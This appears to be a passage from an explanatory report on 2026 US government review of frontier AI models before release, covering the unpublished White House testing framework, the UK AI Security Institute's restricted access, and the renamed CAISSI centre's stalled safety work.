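In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers because smaller ones have to guess the rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

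Later releases brought a dispute with Britain, whose testers had helped to examine Fable 5 before its launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports in late September that Britain's AI Security Institute wouldn't get the two companies' new models. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to wait for an American review. The institute said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a British minister said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others. A review that keeps experienced foreign testers waiting could mean a model is tested less thoroughly before launch than it would have been with no review.

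CAISI has become harder to follow. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, it worked with Scale AI on a 600-question test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its own safety assessments, had no permanent director and was reporting informally to the White House, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Its budget is $10 million a year, a tenth of what the draft federal bill implies.

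The White House Accord didn't add a government veto. Because the August framework is private, outsiders can't reliably tell which models released since then went through a government review or whether officials asked for changes. The delays they know most about from that autumn, such as OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, are ones the companies chose to announce.
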